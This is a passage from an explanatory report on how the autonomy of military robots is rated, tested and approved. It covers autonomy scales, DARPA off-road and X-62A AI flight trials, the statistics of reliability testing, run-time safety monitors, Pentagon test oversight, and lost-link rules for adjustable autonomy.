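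Averaging is also doubtful because, as NIST concedes, the steps between levels may be unequal, as they are on the single-number scales. An average can hide a weakness that ruins the mission. NIST's example is a robot with poor perception, which may be unable to carry out complex tactics however well its software plans them. In such cases NIST would use the lower score instead of the average. In the forest example, the operator learns more about where the robot will need help from its lowest independence score, the 1 for getting round blockages, than from its average of 2.

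NIST acknowledged that a full rating would also take an enormous amount of effort, because every mission would have to be broken down in every required environment. In 2007, many of the scales were unfinished, and there were no formulas for the environmental factors. Such formulas would be hard to write. Clay, for example, may be easy to cross until heavy rain makes it almost impassable for a light robot, so a rater would need to know the recent weather as well as the soil type.

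Comparisons between different kinds of robot are harder still. NIST's group discussed whether an ant and a robot have the same level of autonomy if neither needs an operator. It also couldn't settle whether a large ground vehicle, which can cross wide ditches but not narrow bridges, should rate above or below a small one. The group left open whether comparisons between programmes were feasible.

Small-drone testers have avoided some of this by comparing similar machines on the same tests. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), for drones that fly underground and in cramped buildings, gives each drone a score on each of the three axes and a combined score. The scoring reuses data from the handbook's other tests, which limits the extra testing needed. But the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023) lets users add or remove features on each axis, so two laboratories could give the same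 drone different scores.

Other frameworks are hard to apply even to one class of machine. *A Quantitative Autonomy Quantification Framework for Fully Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2023) describes a test of ten such frameworks on six uncrewed aircraft. Only four could classify all six, and only one could do so unambiguously.

### Rating the machine apart from its mission

US Army engineers Durst, Gray and Trentini (2011) proposed a rating for ground vehicles that leaves out the mission and the environment in *A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level*. The rating, called non-contextual autonomous potential (NCAP), is based on tests of the vehicle's components. Durst and Gray returned to it in a 2014 report on measuring autonomy.

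*Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Hertel, Donald and colleagues, 2021) explains how NCAP works and applies it to seven small drones. The first part of the rating is a level from 0 to 3. A drone at level 0 has sensors but builds no model of its surroundings. At level 1 it builds a model, for example by detecting objects, but a person still flies it. At level 2 it also makes plans, and at level 3 it carries them out without help. The second part is a score for components, such as flight time, camera resolution, speed and number of sensors.

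Three of the drones reached level 3, one reached level 1 and three were at level 0. The drones with better components were not always more autonomous. With equal weights, one of the level 0 drones ranked second or third for its components, while one of the level 3 drones ranked between fifth and seventh.

The component rankings depended heavily on how the features were combined. Hertel and colleagues tried four ways of putting the features on a common scale before adding them up. With the same data and weights, the level 1 drone came last by two of these methods and second by another. The researchers preferred to multiply the features together, because the result then doesn't depend on the units. Multiplication still requires a choice of weights, and when they gave 30 percent of the weight to the number of pre-programmed behaviours, one drone fell from third to sixth.

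Durst and Gray added the level and the component score. Hertel and colleagues objected that these measure very different things and plotted them as two coordinates instead, which is more informative. But they then measured each drone's distance from the best one, which again combines the two measures into a single number. With multiplication and the second set of weights, the drone that a person has to fly is closer to the best than one of the drones that fly themselves.

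The supply robot would have the same NCAP rating on the road and in the forest. A single rating would help a buyer compare products, but it would not help a commander decide where the robot may drive alone. The Army engineers also worked on this problem in *A Framework for Predicting the Mission-Specific Performance of Autonomous Unmanned Systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014), which introduced a measure called mission performance potential. It predicts how well a robot at a given level of autonomy will perform a given set of missions. They calculated it for a target-tracking drone and compared it with the drone's results in field tests.

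Neither approach became the standard measure its creators had hoped for. The ALFUS group joined SAE, an engineering standards body, in January 2008 as a committee on performance measures, according to NIST. Six years later, Durst, Gray and colleagues wrote that the field had not validated and adopted a single definitive measure of autonomy. Both approaches have lasted as research tools. Baker and Phillips reproduced the ALFUS table in their 2025 review, and the US Army paid for Hertel's work on NCAP.

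### Off-road driving in the RACER programme

Off-road driving shows more directly how terrain affects a robot, because testers can measure speed and count how often a person has to step in. The largest recent effort was Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency (RACER), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2021. DARPA wanted software good enough that only a vehicle's sensors and mechanical limits would restrict its speed, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry for machine autonomy algorithms to enable unmanned vehicles* (2020). The benchmark was the speed of a human driver, either aboard or remote.

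In the first phase, the goal was to average 18 kilometres per hour with no more than one human intervention every 2 kilometres. Pairing these targets makes sense because a team could otherwise drive fast and rely on interventions, or avoid them by driving very slowly. Teams received route boundaries, waypoints and a coarse map, but could not use maps from earlier runs. Satellite positions were accurate only to within 10 metres and were not always available. DARPA also planned courses on which a human driver could reach the target speed by more than one route, so that a slow run would be due to the software and not to an impassable course.

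A vehicle could need eight interventions on a 16-kilometre course and still meet the goal. That may be acceptable for an experiment, but no operator can help a supply robot that has lost its link.

DARPA started testing at Fort Irwin in California in March 2022, then moved to harder terrain at Camp Roberts that September, as it announced in *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022). The fourth experiment, in Texas in late 2023, is the best documented. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) describes courses of 5 to 16 kilometres through trees, rocks, hidden ditches and creek crossings. The two teams had never seen the area or any sensor data from it, and had no practice before the official runs. With nobody aboard, their two-ton vehicles completed more than 30 runs and covered over 240 kilometres at up to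 48 kilometres per hour, performing equally well at night.

This is strong evidence that the software could handle unfamiliar ground, at least of that kind. It is weaker evidence of how well it did so, because the announcement gives a top speed but no average speed or count of interventions. DARPA also ran a 12-ton tracked vehicle for about 50 kilometres, but it followed a set route, which is easier.

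*RoadRunner M&M* (2024), a paper connected with RACER, helps explain why terrain matters so much. It reports that off-road software from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory can be unreliable where its laser scanner returns few points, particularly at long range and high speed. The software also takes half a second to estimate from sensor data where the vehicle can drive. At 48 kilometres per hour, the vehicle covers almost 7 metres in that time. This delay may not matter on an open track, but the vehicle has to slow down in tall grass that hides a ditch.

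The software can also be specific to a place. For tests on the 12-ton vehicle, *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* (2025) used a terrain model that its developers had trained for the California hills. DARPA's *RACER's Finish Line* (2026) says earlier systems needed weeks of retraining for a new environment and that RACER cut this to a day.

Intervention counts are difficult to compare between experiments because researchers define interventions differently. *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (2023) counts an intervention when the safety operator has to stop or steer the vehicle because of a poor or dangerous decision. In the Long Range Navigator tests, researchers also counted failure to make progress, but left out some failures of short-range perception because they were testing long-range navigation. Leaving these out is reasonable when studying one part of the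 software, but a commander would need to know about every time an operator had to intervene.

In July 2026, *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* described trials that also counted it as an intervention when the vehicle committed to a route that would force it to double back. The five courses totalled a little over 1.5 kilometres, and the recorded time included the operator's corrections. *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, from the same month, tested a smaller robot at no more than 2 metres per second, or about 7 kilometres per hour. It explains that field tests are necessary because benchmarks on recorded data miss problems that arise when hardware and software modules work together.

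RACER ended with trials closer to military use. In October 2025, Army engineers used the 12-ton vehicle with a rocket-launched explosive line that clears a path through a minefield. In November, soldiers sent the smaller vehicles on long-range reconnaissance during a mock battle at Fort Irwin, where DARPA also held the program's eighth and final experiment. DARPA says the vehicles crossed complex terrain without human intervention in the final tests, but its account includes no speeds, distances or failure counts. The faster retraining is useful to a force that moves to new ground at short notice, although each retrained version needs testing again.

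## Evidence of reliability before autonomy is increased

An army needs to know how often a supply robot is likely to fail on a rear road before letting it drive there alone instead of following a lead vehicle. A short calculation gives the number of test runs needed to estimate this.

### Counting clean runs

The simplest plan is to run the robot n times and increase its autonomy only if it never fails. Suppose its reliability, the probability that it succeeds on a given run, is R, and the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then Rⁿ.

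Testers want a bad robot to have little chance of passing by luck. If they want confidence C, a robot with a reliability of only R should pass with a probability of at most 1 − C:

Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Since R is below 1, ln(R) is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The shortest sufficient test is therefore

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R), rounded up to a whole number.

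A robot must complete 230 runs without a failure to show 99 percent reliability with 90 percent confidence (ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.99) = 229.1, rounded up). To show 99.9 percent reliability with the same confidence, it must complete 2,302 runs without a failure.

| Reliability to show | Clean runs at 90% confidence | Clean runs at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

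Showing that a system meets a failure limit one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many test runs, while raising confidence from 90 to 95 percent takes only about 30 percent more. If none of the 30 or so runs that DARPA's RACER vehicles completed in Texas counted as a failure, they would support a claim of about 93 percent reliability at 90 percent confidence.

A confidence level of 90 percent means that a robot with a reliability of 99 percent or less would pass the 230-run test at most one time in ten. It is not the probability that the robot is good enough.

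Good robots often do not pass the test either. A robot with a true reliability of 99.5 percent fails half as often as the threshold allows, but has only a 32 percent chance of completing 230 runs without a failure. Testers can allow one failure if they lengthen the test to 388 runs, but they have to decide this in advance. If they restart the test after each failure and ignore the earlier attempts, a robot with exactly 99 percent reliability has a 27 percent chance of passing within three attempts.

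The formula does not specify how reliable a robot must be. One option in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is to use the standards that human operators already have to meet. If crewed trucks fail to deliver on 3 percent of runs along a road, a commander might accept a robotic truck that does no worse, or even a less reliable one, because it puts no crew at risk. This approach requires good records of human performance, and according to the guidebook, relevant standards may not exist.

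### What the count leaves out

The evidence from 230 clean runs applies only to the mix of conditions in which the robot made them. Spreading the runs evenly over ten environments would give a fairer estimate of average reliability, but each environment would get only 23 runs, enough to show about 90 percent reliability there. Showing 99 percent reliability in each of the ten would take 2,300 runs.

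The number of environments to test also grows quickly. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, day or night, and three states of the radio link make 120 combinations, which would need 27,600 runs. Adding other vehicles, bystanders and enemy actions brings the number of possible combinations into the billions or trillions, according to the Department of Defense guidebook.

Engineers do not have to test every condition if they understand why the machine works. They can test a bridge at a few loads and calculate the rest, because the physics between those loads is well known. But they may have no comparable model for predicting how software that has learned from examples will behave. The guidebook describes a vision system that appears to recognise stop signs but reacts to a certain shade of red. It could pass hundreds of runs before it mistakes a red barn for a stop sign. Ratings of environmental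 difficulty like those in ALFUS can help testers choose varied conditions, but they can't reveal that the vision system depends on the colour red.

Software updates can make the earlier count obsolete. If a team makes 100 clean runs a month and updates the driving software every month, no version gets past 100 runs, enough to show 97.7 percent reliability. Restarting the count would be too strict for an update that only changes the colour of a warning light. Testers can instead repeat a fixed set of earlier tests, known as regression tests, and concentrate new runs on the functions that the change could affect. This is harder with a retrained neural network, because a change meant to improve driving on snow can alter what the robot does on sand.

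Some systems could keep learning after delivery, so test results would describe only how they behaved when tested. In the guidebook's example, a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches learns to avoid brown surfaces, and testers must then find out how it behaves on other brown ground. A system can also overwrite its training for rare situations because it spends most of its time in common ones.

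**Rare events** may never occur in testing. If a child runs in front of the robot on one run in 1,000, there is about a 79 percent chance that 230 runs will include no such event. Waiting for 230 natural encounters would take about 230,000 runs, so testers have to stage them with dummies. Staged trials show how well the robot copes with the event, but testers need separate data on how often it happens.

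Past tests predict a robot's reliability only if future conditions resemble past ones, and an adapting enemy can change those conditions. A robot might succeed on 99 percent of runs until the enemy discovers that reflective foil confuses its sensors half the time. If the enemy then uses foil on a tenth of runs, overall reliability falls to about 94 percent. More test runs without foil would only have made the testers more confident in an estimate that was too high. Their time is better spent giving a hostile team access to the robot and rewarding the team for finding such tricks, though nobody can know how many remain.

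Friendly forces also change the conditions. US crews learned to hit moving vehicles with the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. An autonomous weapon given a similar new job would have to adjust without a crew's help.

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) conclude in *Assured Autonomy* that assurance depends on context and is "not once and for all". To argue usefully that a machine is safe, one has to state which environment, threats and kinds of fault the argument covers.

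### From simulation to service

No single kind of test can supply all this evidence, so the Department of Defense guidebook combines several kinds and gradually expands testing from individual software components to complete vehicles.

**Simulation** comes first because failures there do no harm. Fast computers can test the software in a very large number of scenarios, and a search program can look for the conditions in which it starts to fail. The 2,302 runs that would take months on a road might take an afternoon. However, they show reliability only in the simulator, where mud, for example, behaves as the programmers assumed it would. Testers need live runs to check the simulator's predictions, including its predictions of failure.

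**A controlled range** adds real hardware while testers keep control of the conditions. They can cut the radio link at a chosen moment, feed the robot false positions, or put its software on a cheaper vehicle. They can also mix real and simulated objects. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) describes a test in which two satellites fly 50 kilometres apart but behave as though they were 1 kilometre apart. A supply robot could similarly avoid simulated pedestrians in an empty field.

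Uncrewed machines allow riskier trials at this stage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should adapt its test safety policies to them, because losing one may cost money without killing anyone. It also points out that a component with good technical scores may not perform well in operations.

A realistic trial tests the robot alongside ordinary soldiers and other units, against an opposing force that is free to adapt. Engineers who know the robot well should not assist, since their help can hide problems. Developers should not know the test in advance. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers of systems that use AI to withhold an independent set of test data, including examples unlike the training data, so that developers can't tune the software to pass.

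**Limited fielding** means using the robot in real operations, but only for the narrow job it has been tested on and passed. The guidebook calls its version task-based certification and compares it to the way people earn qualifications one at a time. Its weakness is that it relies on evaluators' judgement. They have to decide which scenarios represent the task, and they may disagree about whether the robot handled a complicated one well.

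The robot can also practise planning a harder task without carrying it out. NASA had AEGIS, software that picks rocks for a Mars rover to study, work through more and more of the planning before letting it carry out an observation. Similarly, a supply robot could choose routes while its driver continued to steer, and engineers could compare its choices with the driver's. They could find bad choices safely, but could not see the consequences, because the driver would not have followed the robot's route.

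Monitoring continues after a robot is fielded. Under the Department of Defense manual, programmes need a plan for detecting changes in the incoming data, criteria that trigger new tests, and support for returning to an earlier version or a safer mode. Failure counts can help show whether a robot has become less reliable. If it still succeeded in 99 percent of runs, it would average 10 failures in 1,000 runs and have less than a 1 in 200 chance of reaching 20. Twenty failures would therefore be a good reason to restrict the robot while engineers investigated.

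Wartime use could supply this evidence quickly, since Ukraine's ground robots ran more than 13 times as many missions in October 2026 alone as the 2,302 runs in the table. For each mission, analysts would need to know what the software controlled, which version was running, what the conditions were and what caused any failure. They would also have to include missions from which the robot never came back, even though its logs were lost.

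Testers can also plot failures over time to see whether a design is improving. The guidebook cautions that most statistical models for such curves don't account for changes in the environment. The failure rate may fall because the software improved or only because muddy ground dried out.

### A trusted controller in reserve

Even a long test record leaves some dangerous errors undiscovered. Run-time assurance limits their effects by adding a monitor that hands control to a simpler, trusted controller when the main one nears a safety limit. It works in five steps:

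1. The main controller proposes a command, such as a turn at a certain speed.
2. The monitor reads the vehicle's position, speed and tilt, and predicts where the command would take it.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup controller could still make the vehicle safe from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over and performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking.
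5. Once the vehicle has enough margin, the monitor returns control to the main controller or waits for a person. It records what happened.

A robot driving towards a ravine at 5 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second, needs 6.25 metres to stop. It travels another metre while the monitor reacts. With a further metre as a margin, the monitor has to begin reacting 8.25 metres from the edge. It can do this without information about why the main software is driving towards the ravine, so the method is attractive for software that nobody can fully explain.

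The monitor must account for ground conditions. If wet mud halves the braking force, the robot needs 13.5 metres to stop and goes over the edge. A monitor therefore has its own operating envelope. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that the safety boundary is difficult to define, that monitoring adds to the computing load, and that the monitor itself must be tested.

Adding a monitor that catches the main controller's errors can reduce the amount of testing. Showing directly that a robot avoids dangerous errors on 99.99 percent of runs, at 90 percent confidence, takes 23,025 runs without such an error. With a monitor, 230 error-free runs could show that the controller makes dangerous errors on no more than 1 percent of runs, and 230 staged errors, all caught, could show that the monitor misses no more than 1 percent of them, each at 90 percent confidence. Multiplying the two rates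 gives the same limit of one in 10,000 after 460 trials. However, the combined confidence is only about 80 percent, and the staged errors have to resemble the ones the controller really makes. If the monitor and controller use the same camera, mud on the lens can also make both fail at once.

NASA's Curiosity rover has a simple safety monitor. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the software checks the rover eight times a second while it drives and stops it if, for example, it tilts too far.

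The best-known military case is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began fielding on F-16s in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in an automatic recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map. If that path comes too close to the ground, the computer rolls the wings level, pulls up at about five times the force of gravity, and then gives control back to the pilot. The designers ranked avoiding harm first and not interfering with the pilot second, ahead of preventing collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, because pilots would switch it off if it kept interrupting normal low flying.

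In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled his aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. These rescues are stronger evidence than any test flight because they happened in ordinary service, when the pilots weren't expecting them. But the system only prevents collisions with the ground, not with other aircraft, and it does so by pulling up, which a fighter can nearly always do. A ground robot has no equally good escape, because stopping may prevent a crash but leave the robot in view of an enemy drone.

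### AI pilots in the X-62A

A fallback can also let engineers test software they do not yet trust. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which began in 2019, used dogfighting to study how people and AI could share combat flying. In a simulated contest in August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil. The software had perfect information about its opponent's position, which real sensors would not have given it.

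The programme then moved to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that can run experimental flight-control software and imitate other aircraft. Pilots aboard could switch the AI off at any time. The aircraft's safety system could also disconnect the experimental software and restore the ordinary controls if the aircraft exceeded set limits. The AI first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems on those first flights but some differences from the simulations.

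DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software by September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew against a crewed F-16. The AI flying it began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA did not announce who won, but the safety pilots never had to switch the AI off during the dogfights.

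The flights were largely an achievement in test engineering. The team repeatedly changed software that could have crashed the aircraft, and flew the aircraft close to another one without an accident. The flights are much weaker evidence of reliability. Even 21 clean flights with identical software would support a claim of only about 90 percent reliability, and this software kept changing. The flights also relied on pilots in the cockpit as a safeguard, which an uncrewed fighter would not have.

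Later projects extended this work. In April 2024 the first F-16s arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida for VENOM, an Air Force project to convert several of them into test aircraft for autonomy, again with pilots aboard. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme worked on combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. There the software has to work from uncertain sensor data, and the absence of that uncertainty was the most artificial part of the 2020 contest.

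### Separate scales for readiness and trust

The X-62A's AI was ready for a test flight with two pilots watching, but not for service. Engineers often describe such differences in readiness using NASA's Technology Readiness Levels, which run from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a system proven in missions. A group from the US Space Force, NASA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, adapted this idea to autonomous spacecraft. Its Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, described by Hobbs and colleagues, grade technical readiness and human trust separately.

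| Level | Technical readiness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers have identified a use and some risks, but written no code | The designer finds the concept acceptable |
| 2 | Researchers run simplified simulations | The designer understands how the system does its task |
| 3 | Early prototypes perform basic functions in rough simulations | A tester accepts and understands its performance |
| 4 | Prototype code for every algorithm runs in simulation, in a few scenarios | The tester does so in varied conditions, including ones that could cause errors |
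| 5 | The software works in real time with highly realistic inputs | An operator accepts and understands it in simulation |
| 6 | The code meets flight standards and runs on suitable hardware | The operator does so in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype works in the final environment or a close match | The operator does so in an operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system passes all formal tests, including stress tests | The operator does so in varied conditions, including ones known to cause errors |
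| 9 | The system has succeeded in missions for several programmes | The whole community of operators accepts and understands it |

Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary neural network that docks one satellite with another. At technical level 7, the real satellite is tested in orbit with a simulated partner, so there is no second satellite to hit. At level 8, it approaches a real satellite in phases, and before each phase it calculates what it would do and requests permission. The operators then separate the two satellites and repeat the docking from other angles and in different light.

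Keeping the trust and readiness scales separate helps with decisions about autonomy. Operators may be overconfident in a system they trust before it is ready, or leave a ready system unused because they don't trust it. Developers also can't get past level 4 on the trust scale without presenting the system to an operator.

The levels are too loose, though, to determine when a machine should be given more autonomy. They set no reliability target, confidence level or number of trials. Technical level 4 asks for a "relatively small but sufficient" number of scenarios, and evaluators could disagree about what is sufficient. The trust levels record whether people accept and understand the system, but not whether their acceptance is justified. Trust level 9 calls for universal acceptance, so a single operator could block it. Technical level 9 requires earlier missions, so a machine cannot reach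 it before its first use.

The software requirement at technical level 7 also seems to be a drafting error. It repeats the level 3 requirement for early prototype code, although level 6 already requires code that meets flight standards. Hobbs and colleagues present the scale as a starting point and ask people who try it to report back. Their appendix also summarises a separate scale for machine learning, which has a rule worth borrowing: any change to a deployed system returns it to level 7.

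The levels would work better as a checklist within a stricter approval process. For the supply robot, approval might cover driving alone on paved rear roads in daylight, with one named software version. It could require 230 runs without a failure on roads chosen at random from those in use, separate trials with staged obstacles and jamming, and a tested monitor. Operators would need to reach trust level 7 for that task. Approval would lapse after a major update or an unexpected rise in failures. Night driving would need separate approval, as would firing a weapon, which also needs legal review.

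### Pentagon guidance and a smaller test office

US guidance already includes most parts of such a gate. The September 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, in which engineers find faults and check a system against its specifications. A companion, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), was published in February. The December 2024 manual covers operational testing, which checks whether troops can use the system effectively in realistic conditions.

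Unlike the guidebooks, which recommend methods, the Pentagon's operational test manual sets requirements. As issued, it excluded generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards, until test procedures for them had matured. Reinforcement learning is used in some of the most ambitious autonomous systems, including Heron's dogfighting software and the docking network in Hobbs and colleagues' example.

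The manual came from the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently of the people who buy them. The services run most of the trials, and the office oversees their plans and reports the results to Congress. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff by more than half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports Hegseth's argument that the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of good weapons. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the order also ended contractor support within seven days.

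*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from Congress's audit agency, GAO, reports that the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare team, under which ground robots would most naturally fall, shrank from 19 posts to 5. The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025.

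Staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. Stopping one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The staff were warning of a risk, and their own office had shrunk, but the loss of expertise is a plausible problem for autonomous systems in particular, because someone has to judge whether a withheld data set is varied enough or whether a software change invalidates last year's trials.

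The office may not oversee some weapons that are bought quickly. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on a route that skips some of the usual steps in buying weapons. Office staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some testing. The office may soon have even less capacity. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, while a Senate bill would give it new duties for testing autonomous weapons.

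Outsiders have also found it harder to check the results. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has republished them. The Pentagon said this was meant to strengthen operational security. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that two members of Congress demanded an explanation. In mid-August, POGO found that anyone who knew the files' addresses could still open them on the site.

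## Changing the level of autonomy during a mission

Testing and approval settle how much freedom a robot has at the start of a mission. During the mission, the enemy may jam its radio, fog may obscure its cameras, or its operator may have to turn to another vehicle. Adjustable autonomy allows the division of control between human and robot to change during a mission. Designers must decide who can make a change, what triggers one, and what the robot may do when nobody can reach it.

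### Who can change the setting

*A Mini-Review on Mobile Manipulators with Variable Autonomy* (Contreras, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2024) sorts systems by whether only the person, only the machine, or both can change the level of autonomy. It uses the term "adjustable autonomy" only for systems where the person alone can change the level, while other researchers use it for all three groups. It treats shared control separately because the person and the software act at the same time. For example, an operator might steer while the software slows the vehicle near obstacles.

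If only the operator can change the level of autonomy, the robot can't adapt when the operator is busy or out of contact. If only the robot can change it, it reacts quickly, but the operator may not realize that the software has just stopped steering. If both can change it, the system needs a rule for conflicts, such as always following the operator's command.

A supply run involves a commander as well as an operator. The operator can take over the steering at any time. Whether the robot may go on alone past the last safe crossroads is more naturally the commander's decision, since the commander answers for the cargo and for the soldiers waiting for it. Letting the robot reduce its own autonomy by stopping and requesting help carries little danger, at least where it can stop safely. *MOSAIC* (2026) describes a team of robots that works roughly like this. Each robot carries out its mission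 alone when it can, but if an operator has to choose an exact measuring position, the robot suspends the mission and waits. The operator can also give it single tasks or drive it directly.

Once a robot loses its communications link, nobody can approve its next step, so the commander has to grant any permission to act alone before the robot leaves.

### What triggers a change

*Intent-Driven LLM Ensemble Planning for Flexible Multi-Robot Disassembly* (2025), a paper on robots that take apart car batteries, lists four kinds of trigger for changing the level of autonomy: the context, the operator's workload, the phase of the mission and the condition of the robot. For military robots, the radio link is usually the most pressing trigger.

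The link between a driver and a robot can become too slow for remote driving long before it fails. Suppose the driver needs 1 second to react and the link adds 0.2 seconds. A robot moving at 3 metres per second travels 3.6 metres before it starts to respond. If the link delay rises to 2 seconds, the robot travels 9 metres, and it would have to slow to 1.2 metres per second to bring that distance back to 3.6 metres. Contreras and colleagues suggest switching to control on board the robot when the delay is long, and back to manual driving when it is short. They also found that researchers often ignore delays or don't measure them, so there is little evidence on how long a delay should trigger the switch.

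When a robot loses satellite navigation and estimates its position from wheel turns, its error grows gradually as it drives. If the error is 2 percent of the distance driven, the robot could be 20 metres out after a kilometre, which is enough to put it on the wrong side of a minefield marker. A limit on distance or estimated error therefore makes more sense than a limit on time.

The machine's confidence can also trigger a change in its level of autonomy. Contreras and colleagues describe a giant excavator that requests an operator when its estimated chance of success falls. This works only if the estimate is accurate. Software may mistake a red barn for a stop sign with high confidence, in which case it won't request an operator.

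Workload is the hardest trigger to measure. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, list five ways of deciding when to switch on extra automation:

- A critical event occurs, such as an incoming attack.
- The operator's performance drops.
- Bodily measurements suggest that the operator is overloaded.
- A model predicts that operators will struggle at this point.
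- The system combines several of these.

Critical events are easy to write into a plan, but planners have to think of them in advance, and the operator may be coping well when one occurs. Measuring the operator avoids that problem but requires more equipment and increases the chance of false readings.

### Four states for a supply robot

Designers can write the limits as a set of states, each with its own permissions. The table below shows an example for an unarmed supply robot that normally drives itself while an operator watches. The times and distances are invented, and a real team would base them on tests.

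| State | Begins when | The robot may | The robot may not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal control | Video and commands arrive with little delay | Follow the approved route and steer round obstacles | Leave the approved corridor without permission |
| Degraded link | The delay exceeds 1 second, or video breaks up for 3 seconds | Continue at walking pace and send short status messages instead of video | Start a new task or enter a marked danger area |
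| Lost link | No valid signal arrives for 10 seconds | Stop for 30 seconds, then retrace its path for up to 500 metres to the last place with a good link, or to cover | Go forward, unload or choose a new destination |
| Recovery | A good signal returns and lasts 20 seconds | Hold still and send its position, faults and recent images | Resume the route before the operator accepts control |

The 20-second wait in the last row keeps the robot from switching back and forth when the signal flickers. Without it, an operator could start steering and lose control of the robot again a moment later.

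A robot that loses its link to the operator can retreat, stop or continue. Stopping can leave it exposed, and if it continues, it can't receive new orders. The best choice depends partly on the cargo. If the robot is carrying a casualty to a hospital, a commander might let it continue, because turning back would take the patient towards the fighting.

An enemy can also exploit a fixed rule. If Russian troops learn that a robot always stops for 30 seconds when its link fails, they can jam it where their artillery is ready to fire. Varying the response would make this harder, but it would also make the robot less predictable to its own side.

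The table covers only the link. Jamming often removes satellite navigation at the same time, and a robot that cannot determine its position may be unable to retrace its path. Three link conditions and two navigation conditions make six combinations, each of which needs a permitted action that has been tested. For an armed robot, the lost-link row would also have to specify what happens to the weapon, which raises legal questions that don't apply to a supply cart.

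### Giving orders as plays

An operator could set all these permissions one by one, but not quickly. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) proposed a faster method to the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Miller had developed it with Raja Parasuraman, borrowing the idea of a "play" from team sports. A play is a named plan that the operator and the software both know in advance. When the operator calls a play, planning software fills in any details the operator hasn't specified.

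In Miller's example, "Overfly target" means getting an aircraft with a suitable sensor close enough to a target to take images. It breaks down into getting an aircraft airborne, flying to the target, photographing it and finishing the mission. Flying to the target breaks down further into a series of waypoints. A busy operator can call the whole play, while one who knows about a new air-defence site can set the waypoints by hand and leave the rest to the software.

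Miller distinguishes three things a supervisor hands over: a task, which can be broad or narrow; authority to decide how to do it; and resources, such as aircraft or fuel. Authority has seven grades, and the supervisor can set a different grade for each part of a play. The last column below shows what each grade would mean for a robot that loses contact.

| Authority | What the software may do | If the link fails |
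|---|---|---|
| Full | Plan and act without reporting | Nothing changes |
| Inform | Plan and act, but report what it did | It acts, and the report arrives late |
| Override | Act unless the supervisor intervenes | It acts, and nobody can intervene |
| Approval | Act once the supervisor approves a plan | It waits |
| Recommend | Propose plans, while the supervisor decides which to use and who carries it out | Its proposals go unanswered |
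| Monitor | Comment on the supervisor's own plan | Its comments do not arrive |
| None | Nothing | The task stops |

Override puts the supervisor on the loop, so if the link fails, the supervisor can't intervene and the robot has full authority. The plan therefore needs a second grade of authority for each part of a play under override, to apply when contact is lost. In "Resupply the second position", for example, the robot could have override authority over its route while the link holds and no authority over new routes once it fails.

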